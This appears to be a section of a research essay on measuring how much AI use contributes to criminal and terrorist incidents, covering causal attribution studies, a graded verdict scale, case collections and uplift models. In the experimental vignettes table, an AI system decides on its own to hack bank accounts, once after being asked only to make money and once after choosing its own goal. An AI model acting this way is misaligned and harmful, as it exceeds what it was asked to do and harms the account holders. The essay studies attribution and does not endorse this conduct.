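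Adding detail to an account makes it more convincing but less probable. If an account has five links, and each has a 0.85 chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole account has only a 0.44 chance. Writing out the rival account in equal detail is a good way to correct for this. Ricks and Liu write that most of what researchers gather in the field is straw-in-the-wind evidence, so even a large body of evidence can give a verdict only weak support.

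Investigators may also stop searching once they find evidence that AI was used. Chats are dated, readable and often stored in one place, while a relative's spoken advice may leave no record. Ricks and Liu compare the researcher to a detective who starts with the people closest to the victim and eliminates suspects one by one. Similarly, an investigator who finds AI use early still has to test the other explanations. The analyst should record where they looked for evidence of each rival explanation and mark the ones that nobody investigated.

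### How people divide causation between a user and an AI

Analysts bring intuitions about people and machines to a case. Carro and Lagnado tested such intuitions in five experiments based on their story of a person and an AI system hacking bank accounts. The first experiment had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. The table gives average causality ratings out of 100.

| Version of the story | Causality ratings |
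|---|---|
| The user asks the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | AI 80, user 42 |
| The user orders the AI to hack | User 82, AI 62 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | AI 78, user 48 |
| The AI orders a person to hack, and the person does it | Person 83, AI 57 |
| The user orders the hacking, and the developer had released the AI knowing it could attack banks | User highest, but not significantly above the developer |
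| The user asks for money, and the AI consists of a language model that plans and a tool that acts | Tool 78, language model 69, user 25 |

When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants always rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, whichever role the human had. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as lacking autonomy, while a person could have refused.

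When the user had asked only for money, the user's causality rating was 51 in the version with one AI and 25 in the comparable version that split the AI into two parts, although the user had done the same thing in both. The split made little difference when the user had ordered the hacking, which is closer to ordinary misuse. Still, an incident report that lists an attacker's models, agents and tools separately may make the attacker seem less important than a report that just says "AI".

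These ratings are a poor substitute for the counterfactual question. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI but thought the losses depended about equally on both. An analyst asked "how much of a cause was the AI?" may therefore answer about autonomy or intent, so it is better to ask what would have happened without the AI. A second analyst could read a version of the file in which the same advice comes from a library book. If the advice seems decisive only when it comes from a chatbot, the analysts should find out why.

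### A graded verdict

*Deviant Machines* rates confidence in who acted separately from confidence in why, which is a good way to report uncertainty even though the paper excludes misuse directed by humans. Its table covers 18 incidents in 16 rows, and confidence that an AI agent acted is high in 13 of them. Confidence in the explanation is high in only one row, an academic experiment on price collusion, because that rating requires a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

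A report on misuse similarly needs one rating for whether the actor used AI and another for whether AI changed the outcome. The scale below is a new, untested proposal. "Probably" means a probability above one half.

| Verdict | Meaning, for the stated outcome and baseline |
|---|---|
| Incidental | Without the AI, the same harm would probably have happened at about the same time |
| Saved time | The same harm would probably have happened, but later |
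| Raised scale or severity | Some harm would probably have happened, but with fewer victims or less damage |
| Probably necessary | The harm would probably not have happened |
| Undetermined | None of the other four is more likely than not |

If AI both saved time and increased the damage, the verdict is "raised scale or severity", with a note on the time saved. The verdict scale has no grade for AI that hindered the actor, so the analyst has to describe the hindrance in words.

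An "undetermined" verdict can hide useful information. Suppose an analyst gives a 0.4 probability that AI was necessary, 0.3 that it raised the scale and 0.3 that it was incidental. No verdict reaches 0.5, so the incident is reported as undetermined, even though the analyst's estimates imply a 0.7 probability that AI made a difference. Publishing all the probabilities avoids this problem.

Confidence in a verdict is high if the verdict holds under every prior and likelihood ratio that the analysts consider defensible, and if someone independent has corroborated the main evidence. It is moderate if the verdict holds under most of those assumptions, and low if the verdict depends on a few doubtful ones. For an "undetermined" verdict, a description of the missing evidence is more useful to readers than a confidence level.

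Here is how the scale might apply to some of the documented cases, with the same actor without any AI as the baseline:

| Incident and outcome | Confidence that the actor used AI | Verdict | Confidence in the verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas: whether the explosion happened | High | Incidental | Moderate | An answer that changed what Livelsberger did and that he was unlikely to find elsewhere |
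| FortiGate campaign: number of firewalls breached | High | Raised scale or severity | Moderate | Proof that the attacker had a ready-made tool that could do the same work without AI |
| FortiGate campaign: one firewall with a reused password | High | Saved time | Low | Records showing that no other attacker tried that firewall in the following months |
| Jonathan Gavalas's armed trip to the storage facility | High | Probably necessary | Low | Messages in which he described the truck before Gemini did |
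| Nigeria: whether the motorcycles crossed the trench | Moderate | Undetermined | Not applicable | The chatbot's answer, for comparison with what the mechanics and riders did |

The two FortiGate rows describe the same attacker and the same AI, but their verdicts differ because each row concerns a different outcome. Changing the baseline can affect a verdict just as much. A database of verdicts therefore needs separate fields for the outcome and the baseline, and anyone comparing two incidents should check that both match. The model's version and date matter too, since a verdict of "probably necessary" may refer to very different systems in 2024 and 2026.

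### What collections of cases show

The number of known plots involving chatbots has grown quickly. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II before his arrest at Windsor Castle in 2021. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, quotes Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, as saying he knew of no other case in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed attack planning. GNET's list for 2025 alone includes plots or attacks in Singapore, Israel, Finland and the United States.

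WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) quotes Tech Against Terrorism's director, Adam Hadley, as saying that the 30-odd cases on its list involve at least 11 different AI tools. This suggests that if any one product were removed, attackers would have others to substitute for it.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in October 2026, examines twelve violent plots that AI chatbots had supported. It focuses on how plotters in Europe and North America used AI to prepare attacks, leaving propaganda aside, and compares this with what experts had expected. ICCT had found at least eleven such plots since the start of 2025. A set like this is useful for showing what plotters ask for and at which stage, but every plot in it involved AI, so it has no comparison group. To estimate uplift, researchers could match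 each plot with one from the same country and year that had a similar target and method but no AI, and compare how far each got.

More cases involving AI don't necessarily mean more uplift. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, points out that as chatbots replace search engines, they will appear in more terrorism investigations anyway. Suppose police uncover 100 plots every year, and the share of plotters who use AI rises from 3% to 40%, as it might in the general population. The number of recorded plots involving AI would then rise from 3 a year to 40, even if plots became no more common or deadly.

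Wells examined three incidents from 2025: the Las Vegas explosion, a school stabbing in Finland, and a man's arrest for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York. None appeared to show AI providing a capability that would have been hard to get elsewhere. Terrorism researchers who reviewed the wider evidence in May 2026 largely agreed. They found that AI made propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but saw little evidence that it significantly increased terrorists' operational capability.

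Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members, published two months later, weaken part of this conclusion. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes the group as having integrated AI into combat and daily operations. The interviews are strong evidence that at least one major armed group regularly used AI operationally. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on public cases, and very few people had been able to interview members of such groups. The researchers' failure to find much operational use was therefore weaker evidence of its absence than it seemed.

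The interviews are weaker evidence against the claim about new capability. The Decoder quotes Juelich as writing that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. The former fighters also credit AI with improvements that experience or foreign advisers might have brought anyway. So the most reasonable revision is that operational use was more widespread than the reviewers thought, but its effect on what the group could do is still uncertain.

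A finding of "no new capability" is also weaker than it sounds. A technique that armed groups have used for decades may still be new to one group, which may have needed AI to learn it. In a war, a gain in efficiency can also decide whether an attack is ready before the enemy moves.

### Why incident counts can't give a rate of uplift

Abraham, Chen and colleagues explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) that a database can't measure risk by itself. The number of entries depends on how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, how much people use the system, and how likely someone is to notice and report the harm. A rise in entries could come from an increase in any of these.

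Abraham and colleagues examined the problem using driverless cars, for which California provides unusually good data. Companies testing the cars there must report collisions, and the state has records of the miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. The AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, listed 75 incidents over more than ten years. The average reporting delay was 170 days, and 57% of months had no recorded incidents. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had no equivalent of miles driven, so they estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

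Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone are inadequate. They recommend that experts use the models to place each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid growth to "rare and mitigated". Health agencies made decisions in a similar way during the Covid-19 pandemic, when case counts were incomplete. A phase describes how common a harm is, which can help a government decide whether to require reporting or audits, but it doesn't show how much of the harm depended on AI.

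They also give an example of how easily people mistake a collection of cases for a measurement. A blog post on the AI Incident Database's site described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" for the claim that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

Collections of misuse incidents also leave out frauds committed without AI, because a fraud is included only if someone found AI in it. Most failed attempts are missing too, because people rarely report a false invoice that they threw away. A developer may know how many people use its chatbot, but not how many of them are trying to commit fraud.

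Suppose a database contains 30 successful frauds in which the fraudster used AI, and 10% of attempts without AI succeed. If the 30 came from 300 attempts, AI users also succeeded 10% of the time, which shows no sign of uplift. If they came from 150 attempts, AI users succeeded twice as often. The database would look the same in both cases. Even the second result could mislead, because the people who chose to use AI may already have been better fraudsters.

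### What risk models need

A risk model compares the total amount of crime in a world with AI to the total without it. Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as:

volume uplift = (attempts per actor × number of actors, with AI) / (attempts per actor × number of actors, at baseline)

For example, 200 fraudsters who each make 5 attempts a year make 1,000 attempts. If AI attracts 60 more people to fraud and everyone makes 6 attempts, the total rises to 1,560, a volume uplift of 1.56. *Efficacy uplift* is the corresponding ratio for the chance of success. If that chance rises from 10% to 12%, efficacy uplift is 1.2, and the number of successful frauds rises from 100 to about 187. A list of AI incidents might include some of the 187, but it can't show that about 100 frauds would have succeeded without AI.

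Murray and colleagues found the largest volume uplifts in their models for phishing by amateurs and data theft by low-skilled attackers. The number of attempts per actor was not the main source of change in any scenario, partly because more attempts bring more risk of arrest. For espionage by the most capable states, the models showed fewer attacks with 2025 AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models that supplied the estimates, whose answers treated AI tools as a hindrance to such attackers and gave overly narrow ranges.

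Data for such models are scarce because attackers rarely publish how many people they employ or how often they fail, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, the language models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts', but their probability estimates were much closer. Volume uplift consists entirely of quantities, so it depends on the figures that the models and experts disagreed about most.

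Graded verdicts could help replace some of these estimates if analysts chose their cases differently. Instead of collecting frauds known to involve AI, they could take a random sample of all successful frauds from banks' files, investigate each for AI use, and then judge whether it mattered. Suppose that 80 of 200 frauds involved AI, and the verdicts are:

- Incidental: 20
- Saved time: 18
- Raised scale or severity: 20
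- Probably necessary: 12
- Undetermined: 10

If the 12 verdicts of "probably necessary" are right, 188 of the 200 frauds would have happened without AI, so AI increased the number of successful frauds by about 6%. If AI was also necessary in all 10 undetermined cases, the increase is about 12%. Adding up the probability that AI was necessary in each case would be more accurate than treating the verdicts as certain.

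This estimate leaves out frauds that nobody detected and frauds that failed because of bad advice from AI. It also combines volume uplift (frauds that wouldn't have been attempted without AI) with efficacy uplift (attempts that would have failed without it). To separate the two, analysts would also need a sample of failed attempts. Banks are better placed than the police to provide one, because they can keep the forged applications they reject.
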